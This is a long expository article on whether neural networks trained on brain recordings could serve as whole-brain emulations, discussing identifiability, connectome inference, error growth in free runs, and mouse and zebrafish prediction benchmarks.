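Once the parcels' activity and the input are known, finer details must not improve predictions of the parcels' next activity or of behavior. This is the roadmap's scale separation applied to parcels. Researchers could look for violations in larval zebrafish, where they can record most neurons. They would average the neurons' activity into parcels, train one model on the parcels and another on the single cells, and see whether the second predicts the parcels better. If it did, the parcels would be too coarse. A tie would be weaker evidence that the parcels are fine enough, since calcium imaging also misses much of the full state.

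To count as an emulation, a model would also have to predict the effects of interfering with the brain. This is hard for a coarse model because an experimenter can raise a parcel's activity in many ways. Stimulating its excitatory neurons and stimulating its inhibitory ones might add the same total activity but affect neighboring parcels quite differently. If so, a model that represents only total activity cannot predict both results. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues more generally that predictions which hold across conditions may be necessary for showing causation, but that finding the mechanism requires manipulating a system's parts.

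Interference can be as mild as choosing what an animal sees. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers had each model design images meant to control the firing of neurons precisely, then showed the images to monkeys while recording neural activity. Some models controlled the neurons better than others, a difference that their prediction scores had not shown.

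Mitelut's proposed Turing test, which compares natural behavior, would probably miss such differences. Aran Nayebi, who runs a lab at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in Brain Inspired's *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* that a Turing test for brain models should also measure how similar their internal representations are to the brain's. That test would come closer to checking what the definition of emulation requires.

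Some evidence suggests that a fairly coarse or incomplete model could work. *Why neural foundation models work* describes a decade of findings that many brain functions depend on patterns of activity across a population of neurons. Researchers can often recover the same pattern from different subsets of neurons, and animals doing the same task have similar patterns. A recording that misses most cells may therefore still capture the pattern. However, most of the results come from one region during similar tasks, or from several related regions during one task. The patterns that many animals share also don't account for the differences between individual animals.

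### Prediction and explanation

Many neuroscientists with no particular interest in emulation also question whether predictive models find the brain's real mechanisms. Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn in their *Neuron* essay *From Prediction to Understanding* that accurate prediction is easily mistaken for understanding. Their example is Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted the planets' positions well but gave a false account of why they move.

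In their modern example, researchers trained foundation models on artificial planetary orbits computed from Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. This is a problem for Mitelut's argument. Unlike a diary, which reveals very little about its author's brain, a sequence of positions reveals nearly everything about an orbit, including the velocities, and leaves only the masses to infer. The models still predicted the orbits without the mechanism, even though the system was very simple and they had most of its relevant state. A brain is far more complicated, and recordings show much less of it.

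Learning to predict sometimes leads a network to represent real structure in its data. Serre and Pavlick note that language models represent parts of speech and relations between words without being taught grammar, and that these representations influence what the models write. They find the evidence from brain models weaker. The mouse model's weights partly match anatomy, but they do not show how the circuits compute. In an interview for The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Pavlick called it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what people do, but also thought it unlikely that the two have nothing in common, and expects a mixture of similar and quite different mechanisms.

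The part of this dispute about explanation doesn't affect emulation. Scientists want an explanation they can understand, and a network with a vast number of weights may never provide one. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said. *Why neural foundation models work* raises a similar worry with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which cartographers make a map as large and detailed as their empire and nobody has any use for it. But such a map would be very useful to someone who wants an emulation.

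The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* discusses whether even science could do without explanations of this kind. Scientific theories are short because people have to reason with them in their heads, but AI models have no such limit. If their predictions led to better drugs and better ways of stimulating the brain, patients would benefit whether or not anyone understood why the treatments worked.

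An emulation must reproduce the brain's mechanism, even if no one understands how that mechanism works. If a model predicts brain activity by some other method, its success on familiar data gives little assurance that it will work in unfamiliar situations. Ptolemy's system, for example, predicted where the planets would appear in the sky fairly well, but it would have been no help in planning a flight to Mars.

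### Whether the model needs a body

In 2026 Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains. The Transmitter reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach. On November 11, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a "Dual Perspectives" article in which Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity well can also explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue the debate in person four days later at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience.

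Mineault had already argued for such models at the Berkeley workshop, in a talk called *Foundation Models for Neuroscience to WBE* (2024). Brunton argues in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that brains and bodies evolved together and that the ultimate purpose of a nervous system is to coordinate the body's movements. The brain receives information about the world only through the senses and acts on it only through muscles and other effectors.

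The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* makes the same case with a video of a recently dead trout. Its body bends in the current and then surges upstream toward a rock, moved entirely by eddies from the rock and the body's own mechanics. A network trained on recordings of live fish might learn to control swimming very differently from a fish's brain, because it cannot separate the body's contribution from the brain's. Training data often record behavior as the positions of a few points on the body, such as knees and elbows, but brains control muscles, and different forces can produce the same position.

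*Why neural foundation models work* accepts that a network could in principle learn the body's effects from data, but doubts that anyone could collect enough. The path from motor cortex to movement depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole life history, so the network would need examples of many combinations of these. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* recommends a different type of model, in which a controller with its own goals acts on an environment through a body and receives the results.

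For an emulation the need is more practical, because in a free run each movement changes what the senses report next. When the model turns its head, something has to supply what the eyes would now see. That could be a simulated body in a simulated room, a robot, or further predictions by the network itself, which would add their own errors. *Breaking the jar* suggests motor neurons as a convenient place to attach a body. All the brain's commands to the muscles pass through them, so modelers can build the brain and the body separately, from different data and at different levels of detail, and join them there. A brain model trained only on fMRI has no motor neurons to attach, so it would need another trained network to turn its activity into movement.

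### What different uses require

People who call such a model a useful emulation may have one of three uses in mind, and the definition of emulation matters much more for some uses than for others.

The least demanding use of a predictive model is as a stand-in for laboratory experiments. The model has to respond as a brain would to the stimuli or treatments the experimenter wants to try. Like Mineault's virtual brains, it doesn't have to match a particular person, and it can be wrong about other inputs as long as its users know which ones. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* describes one such model, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language, as a digital twin for testing theories without human subjects. A digital twin is a model that predicts how a particular brain, or part of one, responds to new inputs, although companies use the term loosely. A model used in place of experiments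 doesn't need a body, because the experimenter supplies its inputs, but it must be trained or tested on the kind of intervention being studied. For example, a model trained only on responses to sights and sounds can help an experimenter choose which film clip to show a volunteer next, but not what dose of a drug to give.

Serre and Pavlick think a model could serve as a realistic simulator if its output were indistinguishable from recordings of a person or group under a rich set of tests. They add that passing these tests would show only that the model predicts well. Good prediction would be enough for many experiments, especially if researchers confirmed the important results in living brains.

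A humanlike digital worker must handle tasks that nobody recorded, keep learning on the job, and see and act at least through a computer. It doesn't have to match any brain's internal activity. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training general-purpose AI on human brain data purely to improve its performance. The argument is that brain activity produces everything people write and say, so with unlimited, perfect recordings a program could in principle reconstruct any text in an AI's training data. The paper calls this scenario unrealistic but useful. Even then, the program would be reading out sentences as a living brain produced them, while a worker has to produce new ones after the recording stops. Resemblance to a brain would matter if the worker was also supposed to have human motives, which good performance doesn't guarantee.

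A copy of a particular person is the most demanding of the three. It must have that person's memories, skills and temperament, and keep learning and changing for years as the person would have. Training first on other people's recordings, as Gwern proposed, would not supply those memories.

One practical test of whether a model is a copy of a particular person is to ask it about events that its training data didn't cover but that old letters or relatives can confirm. A copy should recall roughly what the person would have recalled and report having forgotten the rest, while a model that has only learned to sound like the person will answer just as fluently but get the details wrong.

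## What recordings can and cannot determine about a brain

Whether a model could pass such a test depends first on its training data. If two different brains would produce the same recordings, no training method can determine from those recordings which brain produced them. Statisticians call a system unidentifiable if several explanations of how it works fit the available data equally well. A network that predicts such a system perfectly may implement any of those explanations.

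### Two neurons

Suppose the activity of two neurons, *x*₁ and *x*₂, averages zero and has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. In system A, the first neuron drives the second:

*x*₂ = 0.8 · *x*₁ + noise

In system B, the two neurons have no connection. A third neuron, *h*, which nobody is recording, drives both:

*x*₁ = 0.894 · *h* + noise

*x*₂ = 0.894 · *h* + noise

The correlation is again 0.8, because 0.894 squared is 0.8. If the noise follows a bell curve in both systems, the recordings have exactly the same statistics. In both, the best prediction of the second neuron is 0.8 times the first, which accounts for 64% of the variance (*R*² = 0.64). But an experimenter who uses light or an electrode to force the first neuron to 2 will get different results in the two systems.

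| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the correlation | First neuron drives second | Hidden neuron drives both |
| Accuracy of prediction (*R*²) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Average of second neuron when the first happens to be at 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of second neuron when someone forces the first to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

More recording of the same kind would not separate the two systems.

The difference matters even if nobody ever puts an electrode in the original brain, because everyday events also interfere with neurons. A drug or an unfamiliar smell might excite the first neuron by a route that bypasses *h*. A model that had learned system A would then be wrong about the second neuron, even though it had never made an unusual error before. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between training data and later situations a distribution shift. The same ambiguity affects behavior,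 since a person's calm throughout a year of recordings could reflect an even temper or an uneventful year.

Recording the hidden neuron would resolve the ambiguity in this example, because the best prediction of *x*₂ would then use *h* alone and give *x*₁ a weight of zero. In statistical terms, *h* explains away the correlation. But *h* has to be measured very accurately. If noise makes up 10% of the variance in the recording of *h*, the best prediction gives *x*₁ a weight of 0.29, which looks like a connection. If noise makes up half, the weight rises to 0.67.

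### Working backward from activity to connections

Neuroscientists have long tried to infer wiring from activity, and in simulations they sometimes succeed. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) describes a method that, under ideal conditions, misclassified fewer than 1% of the possible connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons. Accuracy depends heavily on the conditions. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reports a simulation in which added "command" neurons strongly drove the rest of the network. The cells then often fired in unison and produced too few distinct patterns to analyze, and the method used there got even the weak connections wrong.

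In a 2020 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete reported a more general problem. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they simulated a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others, and changed only the overall strength of the connections. With weak connections, the network behaved like a sensory circuit. Medium connections amplified its input, and strong ones turned it into a kind of memory with its own activity patterns.

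Das and Fiete then used a range of inference methods to estimate the wiring. When the connections were strong, the methods reported links between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. This happened even with unlimited data from every cell, so neither hidden neurons nor short recordings caused the error. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) traces it to a mismatch between the process that generated the data and the statistical model used to analyze it. The lab considers some mismatch inevitable with real brains, since nobody has an exact model of one.

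A large neural network can represent many more processes than the methods Das and Fiete tested, which should reduce the mismatch between the model and the brain. But that flexibility also lets it fit the same recordings in more ways, which may make it harder to tell which fit matches the brain.

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, have a more encouraging result, which depends on the precise timing of spikes. When one neuron acts directly on another, the effect appears quickly and leaves a sharp peak in the correlation between their spikes. An effect that takes two connections is slower and leaves a broader peak. This includes the effect of a shared input, as in system B, since one connection leads to each neuron. Direct connections therefore dominate the fastest part of the correlation:

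*C*₁₂ ≈ *V*₁₂ · *C*₂₂ + *C*₁₁ · *V*₂₁*

*C*₁₂ is the correlation between the two neurons' spikes at a given frequency, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are each neuron's correlation with itself. *V*₁₂ is the direct effect of neuron 2 on neuron 1, and *V*₂₁ is the reverse. The final asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which amounts to running that effect backward in time. For the simulated neurons, doubling the frequency divides the effect of a direct connection by about 2.8 and that of a two-step path by 8.

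Wakhloo and Mizera tried this on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, using 5.6 hours of spikes from only 200 of the 1,000 neurons. The correlation between the estimated and true strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. So it is sometimes possible to tell system A from system B without recording the hidden neuron or interfering with the system.

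The result holds for networks that fire irregularly in a steady overall state, but not for activity dominated by collective patterns, which probably excludes Das and Fiete's memory-like ring. The method also used frequencies up to 500 cycles a second, far faster than calcium imaging can follow. Electrodes are fast enough, but a probe recording 3,000 of a mouse's 70 million neurons records both neurons in only about two of every billion possible pairs.

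### The right activity from the wrong circuit

Supporters of activity-trained models might reply that a model doesn't need every connection, as long as it works in broadly the same way as the brain. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this weaker claim in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), using two simulated circuits that add up a signal over time and remember the total. In one, a line attractor, activity excites itself just strongly enough to stay at the level where the input left it. In the other, a feedforward chain, groups of neurons pass the signal along, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end.

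Qian and colleagues fitted a model to 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both were line attractors, even though one of the circuits was a chain. Earlier studies had accepted a circuit as a line attractor if its most persistent pattern of activity took twice as long to fade as the next most persistent one. In both fitted models, it took more than 64 times as long.

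Their explanation is that a model with only a few units can't form a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through self-excitation. A bigger model would have room for a chain, but something in training would still have to favor one. But in their mathematical analysis, models fitted to networks with symmetric connections, including line attractors, did not acquire false attractors.

An emulation with this error could retain information after the real circuit had lost it. It would also recover differently from a disturbance, so Qian and colleagues recommend checking such models by directly perturbing the neurons.

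### Adding a wiring map

A wiring map would remove much of this ambiguity but not all of it. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording it takes to remove the rest. In their simulations, the teacher network stood in for a brain. The student had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as each cell's gain (how strongly it responds to input) and bias (how active it tends to be regardless of input). Some of the teachers were artificial, and two used real fruit fly wiring, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the adult's system for tracking which way its head is pointing.

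The connectome alone often did not determine the network's dynamics. In the recorded talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explains that student networks with identical wiring could perform the same task with different activity. Training the student to also match the activity of a small subset of the teacher network's neurons removed this ambiguity. The student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but the same procedure failed on those neurons without the connectome.

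The difference arises partly because a network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million connections but only 2,000 gains and biases. A student that also has to find the connections can match the recorded neurons in many ways, each implying different activity in the unrecorded ones.

The number of neurons that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar needed to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is always a mixture of ten patterns, the number of neurons to record depends on the number of patterns. This result is very useful for researchers who have a connectome but can record only a few neurons, especially as the theory also indicates which neurons to record first. However, the dimensionality of a whole brain's activity over months of ordinary life is unknown,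 and is probably much higher than that of the activity underlying a fly's sense of direction. The student network also used the same kind of equations as its teacher, which avoids the mismatch that led to errors in the methods in Das and Fiete's study.

In the two-neuron example, a wiring map and recordings complement each other. The map would show whether the first neuron connects to the second, and it would reveal *h*, but it wouldn't give reliable connection strengths. Recordings help with the strengths, though in system B, recordings of *x*₁ and *x*₂ alone determine only the product of the two, 0.8. That is enough to answer the experimenter's question, because forcing the first neuron leaves the second at 0 for every pair of strengths with that product. The combined data can therefore determine how the system responds to interference without determining the individual strengths.

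Modelers have begun to combine wiring data with activity recordings. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes networks based on a piece of mouse cortex for which researchers have both the wiring and the activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. Such datasets are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. For a human emulation, combining the two would mean recording someone in life and mapping their brain after death, which would remove the main attraction of the lo-fi proposal, that it needed no map.

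### Memories nobody recalled

Recordings can miss memories that a person does not recall while being recorded, which is a separate problem from telling one circuit from another. Steven Byrnes objected to the 2021 recipe for an emulated human with the invented example of a kiss from a classmate in fourth grade. Nobody was recording his brain at the time, and he had not thought of the kiss since, so a recording made in adulthood would not contain it. He thought the only way to recover the memory would be to slice up the brain and examine the synapses under a microscope.

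This is identifiability again, with two possible childhoods in place of two circuits. Let *M* be the kiss and *D* the recordings. If the recordings would have been equally likely without the kiss, then

*P*(*D* | *M*) = *P*(*D* | no *M*)

and by Bayes' rule

*P*(*M* | *D*) = *P*(*M*)

Studying all the recordings would not make even a perfect reasoner more confident that the kiss happened, so a bigger network or a better training method can't help.

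Few memories are so isolated. The kiss might have left Byrnes with a faint liking for a particular song, and that could show up in a recording. But many different childhoods could produce the same liking, so it would be very weak evidence of what happened.

A more practical reply is to prompt people to remember. An interviewer with photographs, old music and a list of questions could draw out one memory a minute, or about 175,000 in a year of eight-hour days. These memories would improve a copy a great deal, and relatives might value them more than anything else in the data. But the questions would cover only what someone thought to ask about, and many memories return only with an unexpected cue. The model would also learn only what the person said and what their brain did on that occasion, so it might have to guess if a relative later asked about a detail the person hadn't mentioned.

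The structural route has an advantage here, but so far only in principle. A preserved brain presumably still contains the synapses that store the memory, but reading the memory from them would require inferring function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

### Learning after the recordings stop

Living brains change as they work. If *W* stands for the strengths of a brain's connections, *x* for its activity and *s* for the input from the senses, then

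*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ + *g*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

The function *g* is the brain's rule for learning. An activity-trained model usually approximates only the first equation, with weights that stay fixed once training ends. It can still use information about recent events, as a chatbot can use a name mentioned earlier in a conversation, but only while that information remains in its input or its running activity. A copy of this kind might converse well for an afternoon and not remember the conversation the next day. On Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for learning, complete representation means learning over years.

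Developers can't leave the training program running after the recordings stop, because it would have nothing to compare the model's predictions with. They could train the model on new sights and sounds instead, but backpropagation would then determine how the weights change, so the copy might learn something different from what the original would have learned from the same experience.

To copy the learning rule itself, a model needs recordings from before, during and after many episodes of learning. These are hard to interpret. If a neuron responds differently to the same picture six months later, the person may have learned something or be tired, or the electrode may have moved. A model can fit the change whatever caused it, but only a change caused by learning helps much in predicting how the person will learn next.

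### How errors grow in a free run

A nearly perfect copy of a network can still fail to predict the network's activity for long. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2024) simulated a teacher network of 200 neurons and trained a student on 100 stretches of its activity, each 500 steps long. When the teacher's activity died away or settled into a regular rhythm, the student could predict it indefinitely. When Yu and Huang made the connections strong enough for chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, the student still recovered the connections almost exactly, but its predictions held only for a while before departing from the teacher's activity, at a different and unpredictable time for each neuron.

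They give a formula for how long predictions stay useful:

*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*δ*/*e*)

Here *e* is the error after the first step, *δ* is the largest error the user will accept, and *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. If *λ* is 0.1 per step, *e* is 0.001 and *δ* is 1, the predictions last about 69 steps. Making the first step ten times more accurate extends this to only about 92 steps. In Yu and Huang's simulations, more training data lengthened the useful period at first and then stopped helping.

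Neuroscientists still disagree about how chaotic the cortex is, but models trained on real recordings do lose accuracy quickly when they run on their own predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of worm activity that remain accurate for up to about 20 seconds.

Mitelut points out that an emulation may still work even if its activity departs from the exact path the brain would have taken. Yu and Huang found that the general character of a network's activity is much easier to reproduce than its exact course. Similarly, climate models can't predict whether it will rain on a given day in 2050, but they can simulate plausible weather. An emulation has to remain plausible as the particular person it copies, even if it doesn't do exactly what that person would have done on a given day.

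The more serious danger is that accumulated errors carry the model into states that the brain never enters. Its training data contain nothing about those states, so its later predictions are likely to be worse. Developers can reduce the problem by training on longer runs, which also penalizes errors that appear many steps later. Giving the model a body and surroundings would help too, because it could look again if it lost track of where a cup is. But its surroundings would not correct a slow drift in its mood or its opinion of a friend.

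### More informative data

Recording someone in a wider range of situations, such as under pressure, among strangers or in an argument, would separate explanations that fit a quiet year of recordings equally well. A similar approach may work for neural circuits. A network left alone keeps returning to its habitual patterns, which is why its neurons are so strongly correlated. In Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the activity with a simple input, then recording while the network is still far from its usual state. They think that with enough of this data, even a simple analysis of correlations could beat sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

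Directly perturbing single neurons is more informative still, because it distinguishes system A from system B. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers led by Randi activated neurons in the worm with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often traveled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Perturbation data can therefore correct both a connectome and a model trained on activity alone.

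Such experiments scale badly. Activating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once, at one per second, would take more than two years. Stimulating neurons in groups would save time but make it harder to tell which cell caused which effect. In people, surgeons stimulate a limited number of sites for medical reasons, and nobody is likely to approve a systematic survey of a healthy volunteer's brain.

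A model might need less perturbation data if its design already includes some biology. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis et al., 2025) fitted networks to electrode recordings, then tested them on trials not used in training, in which light had switched neurons on or off. Generic networks predicted these trials poorly, but adding features such as spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice. Brains in general have these features, so modelers can include them without mapping the brain they want to copy.

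### Filling gaps from other brains

Gwern's 2023 plan also uses recordings from other people to estimate activity that wasn't recorded in one person. If one volunteer has recordings from regions 1 and 2, and another from regions 2 and 3, a model trained on both can estimate the first volunteer's activity in region 3.

The weakness of this approach is what it puts in the gaps. In a simple statistical model, the best estimate of some trait of a person is

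estimate = *w* × (the person's own data) + (1 − *w*) × (the average for similar people)

with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*). Here *n* is the amount of relevant data from the person, and *k* is larger when the data are noisy or people differ little. Imagine someone who reacts to insults two points more sharply than average on some scale. If *n* equals *k*, the model will on average put the person one point above average. If no one insulted the person during the recordings, *n* is zero and the model predicts an average reaction.

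"Similar people" can be a narrow group. A good model would use everything it had recorded about the person, so it might fill a gap with the typical reaction of anxious, middle-aged schoolteachers rather than of people in general. This would be close enough for many traits, but the model will tend to omit whatever is unusual about the person and absent from the recordings. Friends might not notice for a long time, because an average reaction rarely seems strange. Unless the developers also have the model report its uncertainty, answers based on other people will look just like those based on the person's own brain.

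## Models trained on animal brain recordings

Most experiments that test parts of the proposal use mice or larval zebrafish, because researchers can record far more neurons in these animals than in people. Some of the resulting models predict how neurons will respond to a stimulus, such as a film, and others forecast a brain's activity from its recent activity. An emulation would have to keep producing activity and behavior without new recordings, while its movements changed what it sensed. A model that predicts the response to every frame of a film could still fail to predict the activity that the brain generates without a stimulus.

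### Predicting responses in mouse visual cortex

The model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* predicts responses to video. Eric Wang and colleagues used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, which stood on a treadmill with their heads held still and watched clips on a monitor. The part of the model that all the mice share learned from about half of these neurons, some 66,000 from eight mice, with more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video. The network has four modules:

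- The perspective module uses eye tracking to work out how the monitor looked from the position of the mouse's eye.
- The modulation module turns running and pupil size into a signal that reflects the animal's state, such as how attentive it is.
- The core combines that signal with the video and computes visual features that change over time. It does most of the work.
- The readout gives each neuron a position in the picture and 512 weights, one for each feature.

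The predicted activity of neuron *n* is a weighted sum of the features *φ* at its position *p*:

*r*ₙ(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ₙₖ · *φ*ₖ(*p*ₙ, *t*)

The sum for each neuron has no term for any other neuron, so the model represents what each neuron responds to but not how neurons affect one another. It therefore always needs a video as input.

To adapt the model to a new mouse, the team froze the core and trained only the other three modules on that animal's recordings. They tested this on four new mice, with 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons each, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best any model could do. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data for the typical neuron's score to pass 0.65 in all four animals, while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour. This is good evidence for one part of Gwern's 2023 plan, that data from many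 brains can reduce the amount needed from a new one.

The team also tested the model on kinds of stimuli absent from its training, including still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and moving noise. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the adapted model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. A model trained from scratch needed more than an hour of video to match that score. The adapted model also reproduced the angle of line or edge that each neuron responds to most strongly, a classic measurement in vision research. For the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the model's estimate typically differed from the real angle by 4 degrees.

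This is real generalization, but the new situations were not very different from the old ones. The mice were still in the same apparatus, passively watching the same monitor. A model that predicts neural activity for a new pattern on a screen might not predict it when the mouse meets a cat or learns that a pattern means food.

The anatomical predictions were often wrong. Wang's team used each neuron's 512 readout weights to predict which of four visual areas it belonged to, and got 68% right, against 25% by chance. For 11 types of excitatory cell, accuracy was 32%, against 9% by chance, so someone relying on the model to fill in cell types would be wrong about two times in three. Some of the cell-type accuracy might come from depth, because the types lie in different layers and deeper images are noisier, but the weights still improved the predictions when the classifier was also given the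 depth.

### What a prediction score means

The scores of 0.55 and 0.65 are correlations corrected for noise. If a mouse watches the same clip twice, a neuron's response will differ between the two showings. The response on one showing can be written as

*y* = *s* + *n*

where *s* is the part that recurs on every showing and *n* is everything else. If *S* and *N* are the variances of the two parts, a model that predicted *s* perfectly from the video would still have a correlation with the single response of only

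*r*ₘₐₓ = √(*S* / (*S* + *N*))

Researchers estimate this ceiling by repeating clips, then divide the model's correlation by it. If the noise has four times the variance of the repeatable part, the ceiling is 0.45, and a model with a correlation of 0.30 on single showings gets a corrected score of 0.67.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a model accounts for, provided its predictions are scaled as well as possible. In this example, the model accounts for 45% of the variance in the repeatable part of the response (a correlation of 0.67) but only 9% of the variance in the response on any one occasion (a correlation of 0.30). So a paper that reports 0.67 and one that reports 0.30 may have equally good models.

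The corrected score is the useful one for vision scientists, who want to know how much of the response to the picture the model has captured, but it is too generous for judging an emulation. Besides measurement error, which an emulation doesn't need to copy, *n* includes whatever else the brain was doing. Someone who sees the same photograph of a house twice might think about dinner the first time and a childhood friend the second. The correction treats that difference as noise, but an emulation of that person would need to have such thoughts too.

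### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

A forecasting model has to predict some of this internally generated activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of such forecasts. Its data come from filming the brain of one six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours, recording 71,721 neurons at roughly one image a second. The fish's head was fixed, but electrical recordings from its tail showed when it tried to swim, and a computer moved the pattern beneath it accordingly. The session covered nine visual conditions, such as a drifting grating, flashes and darkness. A model receives either the last 4 images or the last 256 (about four minutes) and has to predict the next 32 (about half a minute). The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity.

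A model's error is hard to interpret on its own because a quiet brain is easy to predict, so Lueckmann and colleagues compared every model with two baselines that require no training. The first predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The second predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier presentations of the stimulus. Most models beat both baselines in most settings, but when models were given only four images and forecast half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline.

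*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) presents the best of the original models when only four images were available. The model works on the raw three-dimensional video instead of neuron traces. When predicting one step ahead, its error was about 8% lower than that of the best model using traces. With four minutes of context, its advantage in average error nearly disappeared.

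Immer and colleagues also report correlations, which give a better sense of how much remains unpredicted. Over the half-minute forecasts, the average correlation between the video model's predictions and recorded activity was 0.15 when the model was given four images and 0.19 when it was given 256. The best trace-based models reached 0.12 and 0.16. Squaring the video model's correlations suggests that it predicted about 2% and 3% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity within each half minute. These figures are not corrected for noise, and many of the neurons may have shown little activity worth predicting. The fish saw each stimulus too few times for anyone to estimate how much better a perfect model would do.

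Data from the whole brain has so far improved the models' forecasts very little. This is the more troubling result for emulation, which has to reproduce the interactions between neurons. With a long context, a simple model that forecast each neuron from its own past, ignoring the other 71,720, did about as well as the other models. The video model did use information from other cells when its context was short. To measure how much, Immer and colleagues randomly reassigned the neurons' traces to different cells, which scrambled the relations between neighbors. The error rose from 0.0267 to 0.0272, or about 2%.

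Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium than in other regions. This is a problem for emulation because the pallium probably contributes to learning and memory.

The scoring rule can reward unrealistic activity. If a neuron flashes in one image out of ten, at unpredictable moments, the forecast with the lowest mean absolute error is that it will never flash. A model could therefore score well by predicting a much quieter brain than the real one, and in a free run its later predictions would be based only on that quiet activity. Lueckmann and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest also measuring whether predicted activity looks realistic and using models that generate several possible futures.

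AI systems have started to design forecasters for this benchmark. One, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), wrote a model that combines each neuron's recent activity with a learned summary of the state of the whole brain. Another, described in *Aster* (2026), took about two and a half days to produce a program that matched the video model's one-step error of 0.0182 with 190 times less computing. Automated design could greatly reduce the resources needed for modeling, but it can't provide more hours of fish brain recordings.

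### Combining animals, regions and species

A two-hour recording is short, so researchers would like to train on many animals at once. But a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another, and each recording captures a different set of neurons. The POYO family of models handles this by learning a separate code for each neuron, a list of numbers that describes how the cell behaves. A network shared by all the animals then processes the coded activity. Adapting the model to a new animal mainly requires learning new codes.

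The original POYO used spikes recorded from the movement areas of monkeys' brains, and its successor POYO+ used calcium imaging from about 100,000 neurons. Both are decoders, which estimate what an animal is doing or seeing from its brain activity. This is very useful for brain implants, but a decoder can't work without a living brain to supply its input.

*Towards a "universal translator" for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) describes a model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of neural recordings. The recordings came from electrode probes in 39 mice performing a decision task and covered 26,376 neurons in five brain regions. The hidden part was sometimes future activity, sometimes the activity of random neurons, and sometimes the activity of neurons in one region, which the model had to infer either from other neurons in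 that region or from other regions.

They score the results in bits per spike:

bits per spike = (log₂ *L*ₘₒ − log₂ *L*ₐᵥ) / number of spikes

Here *L*ₘₒ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded spikes, and *L*ₐᵥ is their probability if each neuron fires at its average rate. A score of zero means the model predicts no better than that assumption, and a negative score means it does worse. In a single mouse, the mixed training scored 0.57 at predicting the last 0.2 seconds of a two-second trial, against 0.42 for a standard method that hides only moments in time. At predicting neurons' activity from that of others in the same region, it scored 0.43, against −0.20 for the standard method.

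So a network learns relations between neurons better when its training task requires them, which may partly explain why models trained only to forecast use them so little. Zhang and colleagues also trained their model on recordings from 34 of the mice and adapted it to the other five, and performance kept improving as they added animals to the training set. However, the mice all performed the same task, in laboratories that had agreed on a common procedure.

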